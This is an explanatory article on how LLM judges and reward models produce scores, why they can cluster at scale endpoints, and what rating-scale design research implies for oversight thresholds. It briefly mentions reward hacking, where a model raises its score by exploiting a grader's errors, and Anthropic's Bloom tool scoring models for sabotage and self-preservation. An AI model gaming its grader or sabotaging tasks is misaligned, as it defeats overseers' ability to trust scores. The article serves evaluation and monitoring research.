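# Extreme scores from LLM judges and reward models, and how rating-scale design affects oversight

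## How AI graders produce scores, and what counts as an extreme score

An AI grader is a model that gives a numerical score to a piece of text, usually the output of another AI system. The score may measure quality, such as how helpful an answer is, or danger, such as how clearly a transcript shows a model sabotaging its task. Language models now write far more than people can read, so developers leave much of the checking to graders and use the scores to train new models or investigate suspicious ones.

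Two kinds of AI grader are common. An LLM judge is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that follows written instructions to grade or compare outputs. Developers train a reward model specifically to score outputs, usually on records of which of two answers people preferred.

Some people suspect that AI graders' scores cluster at the ends of the scale, and that this undermines decisions based on them. This may be true of some graders and not others. Testing it requires knowing how the scores are produced and defining "extreme", since people use the word for several different patterns.

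### What an LLM judge does

The prompt for an LLM judge contains the material to grade, the criteria (the rubric) and the scale. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the model as an expert evaluator and requests a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with some reasoning followed by a whole number. A program then extracts the number from the reply. Some prompts also contain anchors, which are labels, descriptions or examples that define points on the scale. Other prompts are simpler, such as those in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), which gave judges a rubric and a range and requested a single number, with fractions allowed.

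A judge can score one output alone (pointwise judging) or see two outputs together and say which is better (pairwise judging). The two methods can disagree. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may give one output a 5 and another a 4, yet fail to choose the first when it sees them side by side. The order of presentation can also sway pairwise results, so careful users run each comparison in both orders. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a format with no numeric scale to misuse, in which judges answer yes or no for each item on a checklist.

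Even with a fixed prompt, there is more than one way to get a score from a judge. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (roughly, the next word or numeral). Suppose a judge puts 25% on "3", 40% on "4" and 35% on "5" for one answer, and 35%, 40% and 25% for another. The most likely score is 4 for both, so the answers tie. The probability-weighted averages are 4.1 and 3.9, so the first answer scores higher.

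Using the average of a judge's possible scores, weighted by probability, instead of its likeliest score makes a large difference in practice. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had judges score pairs of answers on a 1–9 scale, where people had already marked the better answer in each pair. When the likeliest score was used, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%. Within those tied pairs, the averages picked the better answer 72% and 69% of the time, respectively, so a good part of the judges' apparent indifference came from using only the likeliest score. When judges explained themselves before scoring, the probabilities bunched more tightly around a single number, so the average added little.

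An averaged score is exactly 5 on a 1–5 scale only if the judge puts all of its probability on "5". Two teams could therefore run the same judge on the same answers and report quite different shares of top scores if only one of them averages.

### What a reward model does

A reward model usually starts as a language model too. Developers add a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of a text into one number, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. They then train it on pairs of answers so that the preferred answer gets the higher number. According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), a user can change an LLM judge's criteria by editing the prompt, whereas a reward model's criteria come from its training data, and it usually gives no explanation with its score.

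A reward model's raw score usually has no upper or lower limit, and its absolute level has no meaning. Training depends only on the difference between the scores of the two answers in a pair, so adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. A reward of 3.2 is therefore neither a mark on a fixed scale nor the probability that the answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a score like this needs a further calibration step to turn it into a probability before it can be used as a safety gate.

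It follows that a raw reward cannot sit at an endpoint. Endpoints appear when someone squeezes the scores into a range, and then their number depends on the squeezing. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) offers a worked case, although its scores come from a model's pairwise judgements of its own attempts at a programming task and not from a separately trained reward model. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) first expresses each score as z, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for comparable attempts at that task, and then computes

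u = sign(z) · tanh( max(|z| − δ, 0) / τ )

The function tanh flattens out toward −1 and +1, δ sets a zone around the average where u is zero, and τ controls how quickly the curve flattens. If δ is zero, an attempt two standard deviations above average gets 0.96 when τ is 1 and 0.46 when τ is 4, so the same attempt can look extreme or moderate depending on τ. Since tanh never reaches 1, counting endpoint scores here also requires an agreed band, such as everything above 0.95.

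### Acting on a threshold and learning from a comparison

Whether any of this does harm depends on how people use the scores, and one common use is to act when a score passes a threshold. Bloom, a tool from Anthropic, generates test scenarios for a chosen behaviour, runs a model through them and has an LLM judge score how strongly the behaviour appears in each run. In a comparison of 16 models on behaviours that included sabotage and self-preservation, the headline figure was the share of runs scoring at least 7 out of 10. Suppose a new judge gave every run one point more. Every 6 would become a 7, so the reported rate would rise even though no model had changed. The average score, which Anthropic also offers as a summary, would rise by at most one point, but the rate could rise slightly or dramatically, depending on how many runs had scored 6.

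Developers also use scores for preference learning. They collect two answers to the same prompt, treat the higher-scoring one as better, and train a model on the pair. Adding a point to both scores doesn't change which answer is preferred. The grader can even be harsher on mathematics than on poetry, because no pair mixes the two. Training suffers when the answers tie, which leaves nothing to learn from, or when the worse answer scores higher.

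So thresholds need scores that are accurate in absolute terms, while preference learning only needs scores that put answers to the same prompt in the right order. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) make the same distinction for people rating photographs in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*. Consistent order is enough to identify the top and bottom of a ranking, but selecting every face above a preset score requires raters to agree on the scores themselves. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), however, lists reward modelling among the applications that need calibrated absolute scores. That seems right when training depends on the size of the score, but wrong when it depends only on which answer scored higher.

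### Five patterns in ten ratings

Psychologists who study human raters have names for most of the ways a set of scores can go wrong. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than twenty articles on ratings, mostly of people at work, and found four different definitions of leniency. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, defines the terms more clearly. Severity is a rater's consistent tendency to score too low compared with other raters or with benchmark ratings, and leniency is the tendency to score too high. Central tendency is the tendency to score near the midpoint of the scale and avoid the ends.

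The endpoint share is the fraction of ratings that fall on the lowest or highest point of the scale. A ceiling effect occurs when many items get the highest score, which hides differences among them. The tie rate is the fraction of compared pairs in which both items get the same score and so can't be ranked by it.

The table applies each pattern to the same ten answers, A to J, on a 1–5 scale. All the ratings are invented. The top row gives the scores the answers deserve.

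| Pattern | Ratings of A to J | Mean | Endpoint share | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved scores | 1 2 2 3 3 3 3 4 4 5 | 3.0 | 20% | 18% |
| High endpoint share | 1 1 1 3 3 3 3 5 5 5 | 3.0 | 60% | 27% |
| Leniency | 2 3 3 4 4 4 4 5 5 5 | 3.9 | 30% | 22% |
| Severity | 1 1 1 2 2 2 2 3 3 4 | 2.1 | 30% | 22% |
| Central tendency | 2 2 2 3 3 3 3 4 4 4 | 3.0 | 0% | 27% |
| Ceiling effect | 3 4 4 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 | 4.6 | 70% | 49% |

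The mean doesn't reveal extreme scoring, because it is 3.0 for the rater who overuses the ends of the scale, for the rater who avoids them, and for the deserved scores. The two raters also have the same tie rate, because both merge the 1s with the 2s and the 4s with the 5s. They differ only in the scores they give the merged groups, which are 1 and 5 for the first rater and 2 and 4 for the second. Their scores are therefore equally useful for preference learning.

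A threshold can distinguish these raters, depending on where it is set. Suppose the scale measures danger and a person reviews every answer scored 4 or above. Three answers would go to review under the deserved scores, and the overuser and the avoider would also send three each. With a threshold of 5, one answer would go to review under the deserved scores, while the overuser would send three and the avoider none. At the threshold of 4, the lenient rater would send seven answers and the severe rater one, although both rank the answers in nearly the same order as the deserved scores do.

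Leniency also raises the endpoint share, from 20% to 30%, because scores cannot go above 5. In the ceiling row, the grader is more lenient and raises every score by two points, up to the maximum of 5. Of the 37 pairs with different deserved scores, 23 still receive different scores. A high endpoint share can therefore result from leniency rather than a tendency to favor extreme scores.

Saal and colleagues call bunching anywhere on the scale "restriction of range" and reserve "central tendency" for bunching around the midpoint. The distinction matters for AI graders because bunching around 4 obscures the differences between items as much as bunching around 3. A narrow band of ratings is sometimes correct, so "compression" is a better word when the band is narrower than the true differences between the items warrant.

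### When many top scores are a mistake

Real data usually have no equivalent of the table's top row, so scores above the midpoint don't by themselves show that a grader is lenient. Saal and colleagues object that calling them lenient assumes average performance sits at the midpoint, which employers try to prevent by hiring and training well. Likewise, if a capable model answers a hundred easy questions correctly, a hundred 5s is the right result.

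*Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* (Tumeh, Fekri and Almolla, 2026) makes the same point about checks of nurses' competence, where uniformly high ratings are appropriate if every nurse meets the standard. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989) gives direct evidence that the shape of the scores is a poor guide to their accuracy. It pooled ten studies, with 1,096 observations, that measured both accuracy and the classic signs of bad rating, such as leniency and restricted range. The average correlation between the two was .05, which is close to zero. These studies were of people, and AI graders may differ, but anyone who infers error from a histogram alone needs to show that the inference is justified.

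The inference requires a reference distribution of scores for the same outputs from a more trustworthy source, such as a panel of trained human graders. If the panel gives 15% of the answers a 5 and the judge gives 60% a 5, the difference needs explaining. The reference scores have their own faults. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared twelve LLM judges with human scores on Brazilian practice essays, but the essay collection does not record who the human raters were. He therefore used their scores only to set the zero point for severity, and checked that the differences among the judges stayed the same without the human scores.

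Whether many extreme scores are a problem also depends on what the scale is for. Health researchers commonly say there is a ceiling effect when 15% or more of respondents get the highest possible score. *Long-Term Conditions Questionnaire (LTCQ)*, a survey of patients and social care users in England, found five individual questions on which more than 40% chose the most positive answer and fewer than 5% the most negative. It did not treat this as a problem in itself, since a main aim was to find the few people who answered negatively. Similarly, a safety monitor can give thousands of harmless outputs the same score and still be useful, provided that the rare dangerous one gets a different score.

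### Measuring agreement with a reference

Comparisons between a grader and a reference mostly use three statistics. Correlation, usually Pearson's, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, regardless of the line's slope or height. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between each item's two scores. Intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between items rather than from differences between raters and noise.

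The intraclass correlation has two versions. The consistency version ignores a fixed gap between raters, and the absolute-agreement version counts it as error. If the consistency version is clearly higher, one rater scores systematically higher than the other. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend reporting both versions when raters differ systematically.

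Ordinary correlation and the consistency version cannot detect a constant offset. The lenient rater in the table, who is one point too high on nine answers out of ten, has a correlation of .97 with the deserved scores and a consistency coefficient of .96. The absolute-agreement coefficient is only .71, and the mean absolute error is 0.9 points on a scale whose ends are four points apart. Mean absolute error gives the size of the error but not its direction, so the severe rater also gets 0.9. Comparing the rater's mean score with the mean deserved score shows the direction. Correlation also barely detects compression or overuse of the ends, and is .94 for both of those rows.

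Correlation can also hide large differences in severity between real judges. The twelve judges in Sunkavalli's study all had correlations with the human scores between .47 and .56, which makes them look interchangeable, but the harshest and the most generous differed in severity by 219 points on the exam's 0–1000 scale. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports mean absolute error alongside correlation. It also reports how often judge and human agree on whether an answer passes, since a high correlation over the whole scale does not guarantee agreement at the pass mark.

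## What theory predicts about where scores will fall

In a simple model of rating that applies to both people and LLM judges, scores can pile up at the end of a scale even when the rater has no preference for extreme scores. Reward models need a different theory because their raw scores have no set scale. The formula used to train them implies that their scores will keep spreading apart as training continues.

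### Cutpoints and ties

The cutpoint model assumes that every answer has an exact level of quality, which could be any number. A rater using a five-point scale divides the range of quality into five intervals, separated by four cutpoints, and reports the interval that contains the answer's quality. Nobody observes quality directly, so its units are arbitrary, and statisticians usually assume that it follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) uses the example of a rater who gives the lowest score to 10% of items. The rater's first cutpoint is −1.28, because 10% of values in a standard normal distribution lie below that number.

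A lenient rater might have cutpoints at −2.5, −2, −1 and 0, which create five intervals. Two answers drawn at random tie if they fall in the same interval, so the probability of a tie is the sum of the squares of the five intervals' shares of answers.

| Score | Quality | Share of answers | Chance that two random answers both get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below −2.5 | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | −2.5 to −2 | 1.7% | 0.03% |
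| 3 | −2 to −1 | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| 4 | −1 to 0 | 34.1% | 11.7% |
| 5 | above 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% |

Half of all answers get a 5, and about 39% of random pairs tie. If the rater used all five points equally often, 20% of pairs would tie, the lowest rate possible on a five-point scale. The scores bunch at the top even though the quality of the answers doesn't. Answers that get a 5 range from barely above average to the best in the set, and the rater has no cutpoint that separates them.

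A longer scale helps only if the new cutpoints split intervals that hold many of the answers. Splitting an interval that holds a share p of the answers lowers the tie rate by at most p²/2, which happens when each half gets the same number of answers. Splitting the 5s evenly lowers the tie rate from 39% to 26%. Splitting the 4s instead lowers it by about 6 percentage points, the 3s by less than 1, and the 1s or 2s by almost nothing.

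Suppose a developer replaces the 1–5 scale with 1–10, which adds five cutpoints. Where they fall depends on how the judge uses the scale. If all five divide the old 5s into equal groups, the tie rate drops to 18%. If all five fall below −1, the tie rate stays at about 37%, however many are added there, because the old 4s and 5s produce that many ties by themselves.

Ties are also more likely in preference learning than in this calculation, because two answers to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality. If their qualities correlate at .5, the lenient rater gives both answers a 5 in a third of pairs, up from a quarter.

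Real judges are noisy, so the boundaries between scores are blurred. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, handles this with a standard version of the model in which the chance of a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = σ(αθ − β_k), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the answer's quality, α is how sharply the judge responds to quality, and β_k sets the cutpoint θ = β_k/α, where the judge is as likely to score below k as to score k or higher. Lenient judges have low cutpoints. A score carries the most information about answers near a cutpoint and very little about those in a range where nearly all get the same score. The lenient rater in the table could therefore be good at finding the worst sixth of the answers but useless for picking the best one.

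Ahn's method estimates α and the cutpoints for each judge without human labels, then uses them to combine several judges' scores. On three benchmarks, the combined scores correlated better with human ratings than scores combined by the other methods tested, including plain averaging. This is some evidence that the model describes real judges, although the gain may come mostly from giving unreliable judges less weight.

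The model also implies that a histogram cannot show a judge is lenient. If the answers improve by one unit and every cutpoint moves up by one unit, the scores stay the same. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) notes more generally that cutpoints absorb any change in the location or scale of the underlying quality.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) considers a judge that only ever answers 3, 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Researchers can estimate only two of the four cutpoints from these scores, so they can't tell how bad an answer would have to be to get a 1.

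### Why reward margins grow

Reward models usually learn through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each answer a positive strength and sets the chance that answer A beats answer B to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the reward, gives

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

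Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded preferences most probable, which is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of that probability for each pair:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The margin, d, is the difference between the two rewards. A table in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) gives the loss as 1.31 when the model ranks the pair incorrectly by a margin of 1, 0.31 when it ranks the pair correctly by 1, and 0.049 when it ranks the pair correctly by 3. The loss keeps shrinking as the correct margin grows, but it never reaches zero.

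Each training step on a pair also widens the margin a little more, however well the model already ranks that pair. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) write the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each step, as (σ(d) − 1) times the gradient of the margin d. The first factor is −0.5 at a margin of 0, −0.047 at 3 and −0.00005 at 10, but it never reaches zero.

If some setting of the model ranks every training pair correctly, the data are separable. Doubling all of that model's rewards then lowers the loss, and so does each further doubling, so no finite setting is best. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that ordinary gradient descent on a linear model sends every margin to infinity on such data. The margins grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand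 steps to a million roughly doubles them. The direction of the model's weights converges, so late training mostly stretches the scores rather than reordering them.

The theorem applies exactly to a reward model when training changes only its last layer, because the margin is then a linear function of the difference between the model's internal representations of the two answers. When training changes the whole network, the theorem is only a guide. Training also stops at some point, so in practice margins should grow with training but remain finite.

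Disagreement among the people who label the data puts a limit on the growth. If a fraction p of labels favour answer A over answer B, the average loss for the pair is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

The expected loss has slope σ(d) − p, where d is the margin between the two scores and p is the share of labels that agree. The loss is lowest where this slope is zero, at d = log(p/(1 − p)). *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes this log-odds relationship as a standard result. The best margin is 1.10 when 75% of labels agree, 4.60 when 99% agree and 6.91 when 99.9% agree.

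A large margin therefore reflects how consistently people prefer an answer, which may have little to do with how much better it is. If 99% of people prefer the version of an essay without a spelling mistake, the ideal reward model scores that version 4.60 higher. If 75% of readers prefer a brilliant essay to a good one, it scores the brilliant essay only 1.10 higher. To fix this, some developers add information about how much better the preferred answer is. One variant in *HelpSteer2-Preference* subtracts a human rating of the gap from the predicted margin before computing the loss. With a human rating of 3, a predicted margin of 3 then has a loss of 0.69, the same as a predicted margin of 0 under the standard loss.

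The limit also assumes that p can be estimated from the training data. Preference datasets often contain only one label per pair, and a flexible enough model can memorise every label, including the wrong ones, which brings back the separable case. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes predicted probabilities drifting to 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models, and adds a penalty that guarantees a finite ideal margin. Label smoothing is simpler and treats every label as slightly uncertain. Training as though 10% of labels were wrong would cap the ideal margin at 2.20.

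Margins grow faster for some pairs than for others. Among pairs with nearly equal margins, Xie and colleagues found larger training updates when the model's internal representations of the two answers were further apart. These representations tend to be far apart when one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies, but nearly identical for a correct program and a subtly broken one. Margins should therefore be larger on safety than on reasoning, even where people are equally sure which answer is right.

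### The level that training leaves open

Adding a constant to every reward changes no predictions, even if the constant is different for every prompt. If the model adds C(x) to every answer to prompt x, the margin is

[r_chosen + C(x)] − [r_rejected + C(x)] = r_chosen − r_rejected

and the loss stays the same. Suppose a reward model gives two answers to a coding question 1 and 3, and two answers to a medical question also 1 and 3. A threshold of 2 accepts one answer to each question. Add 5 to both medical scores, and the threshold accepts both medical answers. Subtract 5 instead, and it rejects both. All three reward models have exactly the same loss, so the preference data give no reason to choose between them.

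This is harmless for training on comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same best model in the usual form of reinforcement learning. However, a single threshold across prompts depends on that function, which the loss doesn't control. The threshold might still work, because one network scores all the prompts and may learn sensible levels, but someone would have to test whether it does.

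Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, faced the problem when they combined several reward models. The median or minimum of the models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own C(x), so they added a small penalty on (r_chosen + r_rejected)², which pulls the two rewards in each pair toward opposite sides of zero. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses the same penalty in a reward model for mathematical reasoning.

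This centring fixes the level of the scores but makes a threshold harder to interpret. It pulls the average score of each training pair toward zero whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible, so a positive score means something like "better than the usual alternative" rather than "good". It also does not limit the margin between the two scores, since rewards of 10 and −10 incur no more penalty than 1 and −1.

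Other fixes score each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a reference reward for the same prompt, which cancels C(x). The reference is the reward of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that" for harmlessness, and the estimated 85th percentile of rewards among the starting model's own answers for helpfulness. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces an answer's reward with the fraction of a base model's answers to the same prompt that it outscores. If there are no ties, the base model's own scores are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, however its raw rewards were distributed.

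Eisenstein and colleagues note that a reward model avoids the problem if it learns from labels on single answers, such as whether a comment is toxic. Such labels contain some information about absolute level.

### How a sigmoid produces extreme scores

Developers who want bounded scores often pass rewards through the sigmoid function σ, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The function is steepest at zero and nearly flat far from zero. Rewards of −6, −2, 0, 2 and 6 become 0.002, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.998. The difference between rewards of 5 and 7 shrinks from 2 to 0.006.

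The share of extreme scores depends on how spread out the rewards are. If the rewards follow a bell curve centred on zero, the share that ends up below 0.05 or above 0.95 is 0.3% with a standard deviation of 1, 14% with 2 and 46% with 4. Longer training can stretch the rewards without reordering them, so two versions of one reward model could rank every answer identically and still differ greatly in how many scores look extreme.

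The arbitrary level C(x) also distorts scores once the sigmoid is applied. If a prompt has a high C(x), good and bad answers both score near 1, so Wang and colleagues subtract the reference before applying the sigmoid.

Flattening can be useful. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats the reference 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. People would barely notice the difference, but training on raw rewards favours the second answer by an extra factor of 10. After their transformation, the logarithm of the sigmoid, the factor is 1.01. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) argues on similar grounds that rewards should rise quickly at first and then level off. In its experiments, a lower ceiling on the reward reduced reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the grader's errors.

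### Other proposed causes

The cutpoint model does not explain why a judge's cutpoints would be low. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) suggest that judges default to generous ratings because most responses seem strong with nothing to compare them with. Their experiment found high ratings, but it could not test this explanation because every judge worked without a reference answer.

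Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, came closer. They report that LLM judges often gave the maximum score to several translations of clearly different quality when they saw each one separately. Averaged over six test sets, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 56% of pairs correctly when it saw translations separately and 70% when it saw the candidates for a sentence together. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 52% and 68%. Comparison clearly helps judges tell answers apart, but scoring a group is partly a ranking task, so the improvement doesn't establish that the judges became less generous in absolute terms.

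Giving the judge a reference answer is a more direct test, but the results so far mostly concern accuracy. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that references raised average agreement between pairs of judges from 77% to 81%, which could happen whether the judges were generous or harsh. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that the effect depends on the task. On questions with one right answer, a reference raised judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on correct and incorrect answers) from 0.65 to 0.92. On summaries, where many texts would be acceptable, judges with only a reference did no better than judges with no evidence, and the reference led them to fault correct sentences. Adding a reference may therefore lower scores by making judges fault correct text, rather than by correcting scores that were too high.

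Language models may also learn to rate generously from human writing, which contains many five-star reviews. This is conjecture, and a proper test would compare models trained on text with different rating habits. Human ratings of AI answers do tend to be above the midpoint. But on 2,001 ratings from the FLASK benchmark in Girrbach and colleagues' data, people averaged 3.81 out of 5 and GPT-4 averaged 3.62, which is evidence against the idea that judges are simply more generous than people.

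Preference training might also explain high scores, since a model that has learned to please people may be reluctant to criticise, but this too is untested. The nearest evidence is about confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes work by Jin and colleagues in which training on human preferences made models overconfident, because it rewarded confident-sounding answers whether or not they were right.

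Overconfidence alone wouldn't push a 1–5 score to the top, because a judge could put 99% of its probability on 3 as easily as on 5. Judges also aren't always that confident. When Girrbach and colleagues sampled ten scores for each answer, even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time. Overconfidence better explains extreme scores on yes-or-no questions, where both options are endpoints. When Girrbach and colleagues used the probability of "yes" as the score, most values were close to 0 or 1.

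Some theory instead predicts scores nearer the middle. According to the same guide, when a model with a built-in cutpoint layer is unsure, its probability spreads toward the middle of the scale. The guide cites Gao and colleagues, who found that these models gave too many 3s and too few 1s and 5s even after training on equal numbers of each score. These are specialised scoring models, not chatbots that follow a grading prompt, but they are a reason not to expect every AI grader to favour the ends of the scale.

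### Predictions to check

The theories make predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

- A judge that gives mostly 5s to strong answers should use the rest of its scale on weak ones, and tie less often there. If it gives the weak answers 5s as well, good answers are not the explanation.
- Moving from a short scale to a long one should reduce ties only when the judge uses the new points on answers that used to tie. A judge that moves all its 5s to 10 gains nothing.
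- Reward margins should be wider after longer training and on pairs where people agree more. After a sigmoid, the share of scores near 0 and 1 should rise with training even if the ranking hardly changes.
- Reward models trained on preference pairs should be better at ranking answers to one prompt than at sorting answers to many prompts with a single threshold. Subtracting a reference reward for each prompt should narrow the difference.
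- If judges are generous because they have nothing to compare answers with, a suitable reference should lower the scores of poor answers much more than those of good ones. An equal drop for both would only mean that the judge had become more severe.
- If preference training makes judges generous, a model should give lower scores to the same answers before that training than after it.

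## How many points and which labels: experiments with human raters

A longer scale reduces ties only if raters use the added points, and psychologists have spent about a century testing whether they do. Symonds recommended seven points in 1924. By the time Preston and Colman published *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* in 2000, some researchers had argued for as few as two points and others for more than twenty.

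### One questionnaire, eleven scales

Preston and Colman asked 149 people, most of them students at the University of Leicester, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited recently. Everyone rated the same five features, such as the promptness of the service, on eleven different scales. Ten had from 2 to 11 points, with labels only at the ends ("very poor" and "very good"). For the eleventh, people wrote a number from 0 to 100. Each person got the scales in a different random order, and 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again one to three weeks later.

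The table shows the results for most of the scales. Test–retest reliability is the correlation between a person's ratings on the two occasions. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the answers to the five questions correlate with each other. Criterion validity is the correlation between a person's total for the five questions and a separate overall rating of the place. Discriminating power is a t statistic that is higher when the totals more clearly separate people who gave high overall ratings from those who gave low ones. The last row shows how well respondents thought each scale let them express their feelings, scored out of 100.

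| Measure | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | .88 | .86 | .89 | .91 | .93 | .94 | .93 | .92 | .90 |
| Cronbach's alpha | .81 | .79 | .82 | .82 | .85 | .85 | .85 | .86 | .85 |
| Criterion validity | .83 | .82 | .85 | .87 | .87 | .89 | .87 | .88 | .89 |
| Discriminating power | 19.2 | 16.8 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 23.7 | 22.3 | 23.0 | 23.4 |
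| Lets me express my feelings | 18 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 69 | 73 | 76 | 73 | 79 |

In Preston and Colman's study, scales with two, three or four points performed worst on almost every measure, and most of the improvement from adding points came by about seven. Ratings were slightly less stable on the longest scales, and the 0–100 scale was significantly less stable than the scales with eight or nine points. Respondents found the 0–100 scale the best for expressing themselves but the hardest and slowest to use. Preston and Colman recommend scales with seven, nine or ten points.

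The evidence against five-point scales is weaker than that recommendation suggests. The differences in alpha and criterion validity were not statistically significant, and the five-point scale did not differ significantly from any longer scale in reliability, validity or discriminating power. The experiment gives good reason to avoid scales with fewer than five points, but little reason to prefer nine points to five.

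The study also had no independent measure of the restaurants' quality. It assessed validity by correlating people's detailed ratings with their own overall ratings, so a high correlation shows only that the two agreed. People gave the overall ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, which may have favoured the longer scales.

The validity figures also come from totals of several answers. Five answers on a two-point scale can add up to six different totals, and five answers on a five-point scale to 21. An LLM judge often gives each output a single score, so a short scale could reduce the validity of its ratings more than it did for these respondents.

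### Why the recommendations differ

Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, advise four to seven points. They simulated answers to 30 questions with two to nine options each. Reliability and validity dropped with fewer than four options and hardly rose beyond seven. Preston and Colman found much the same pattern, but their results were less favorable to four points. Because the simulated respondents never got tired or confused, the study could not show whether too many points do harm.

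The classic argument about how many points a rating scale should have comes from *The Optimal Number of Response Alternatives for a Scale* (Cox, 1980), a review of 80 years of research. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* (Van Bebber, Wigman and colleagues, 2019) summarises it as a trade-off between signal and noise. Extra points let people report finer differences, but people who can't tell neighbouring points apart will choose between them partly at random. Cox concluded that no single number suits every purpose, though he thought two or three points were too few and more than nine weren't worth having.

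Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, put this trade-off into a simulation. Their raters perceive each item's true level θ with some error,

perceived level = θ + e, where e has mean 0 and standard deviation σ

and report the interval that contains the perceived level. The cutpoints divide the range from −2 to 2 evenly. When σ was the same for every scale, extra points never did harm, and the gains levelled off somewhere between 5 and 10 points. When σ grew with the number of points, there was a best length, which depended on how fast it grew:

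| σ with 2 points | σ with 20 points | Best number of points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |

The simulation shows how careful researchers could reach different answers with different raters and questions. It can't determine which row describes real people, because the growth in σ is an assumption.

Once a scale has seven points, its coarseness alone reduces correlations only slightly. Sun and colleagues cite a calculation by Olsson, Drasgow and Dorans in which a seven-point scale reduces correlations to about 94.5% of their true size, and a 100-point scale to 99.9%. A true correlation of .60 would be measured as .57 on the seven-point scale and .60 on the 100-point scale. A small amount of extra noise in the 100-point ratings would cancel that advantage.

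Recent experiments still give conflicting results on very long scales. Simms, Zelazny and colleagues (2019), in *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?*, randomly assigned 1,358 students to scales with 2 to 11 options or to a visual analogue scale, which is a line on which people mark a position. Scales with two to five options were less precise, and neither the line nor scales with more than six options improved on six. Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, tested ten formats on 3,434 school pupils. The gains slowed at seven or eight options, but the 0–100 scale and the line were the most reliable.

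Part of the disagreement comes from how reliability was estimated. Yang and colleagues point out that earlier researchers often grouped continuous answers into a few categories before estimating reliability, which loses the fine differences that a line can record. They estimate reliability from a statistical model of the answers, whereas Preston and Colman's test–retest figures come from asking people twice. A scale could do well on the model-based measure and worse on test–retest reliability.

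One scale can also be more reliable than another but less valid. In the experiment by Simms and colleagues, the scales' precision and their ability to predict other measures followed different patterns. Haslbeck and colleagues had students report their moods several times a day in *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment*. Sun and colleagues report that mood ratings on a line correlated more strongly with separate measures of mental health problems than ratings on a seven-point scale did.

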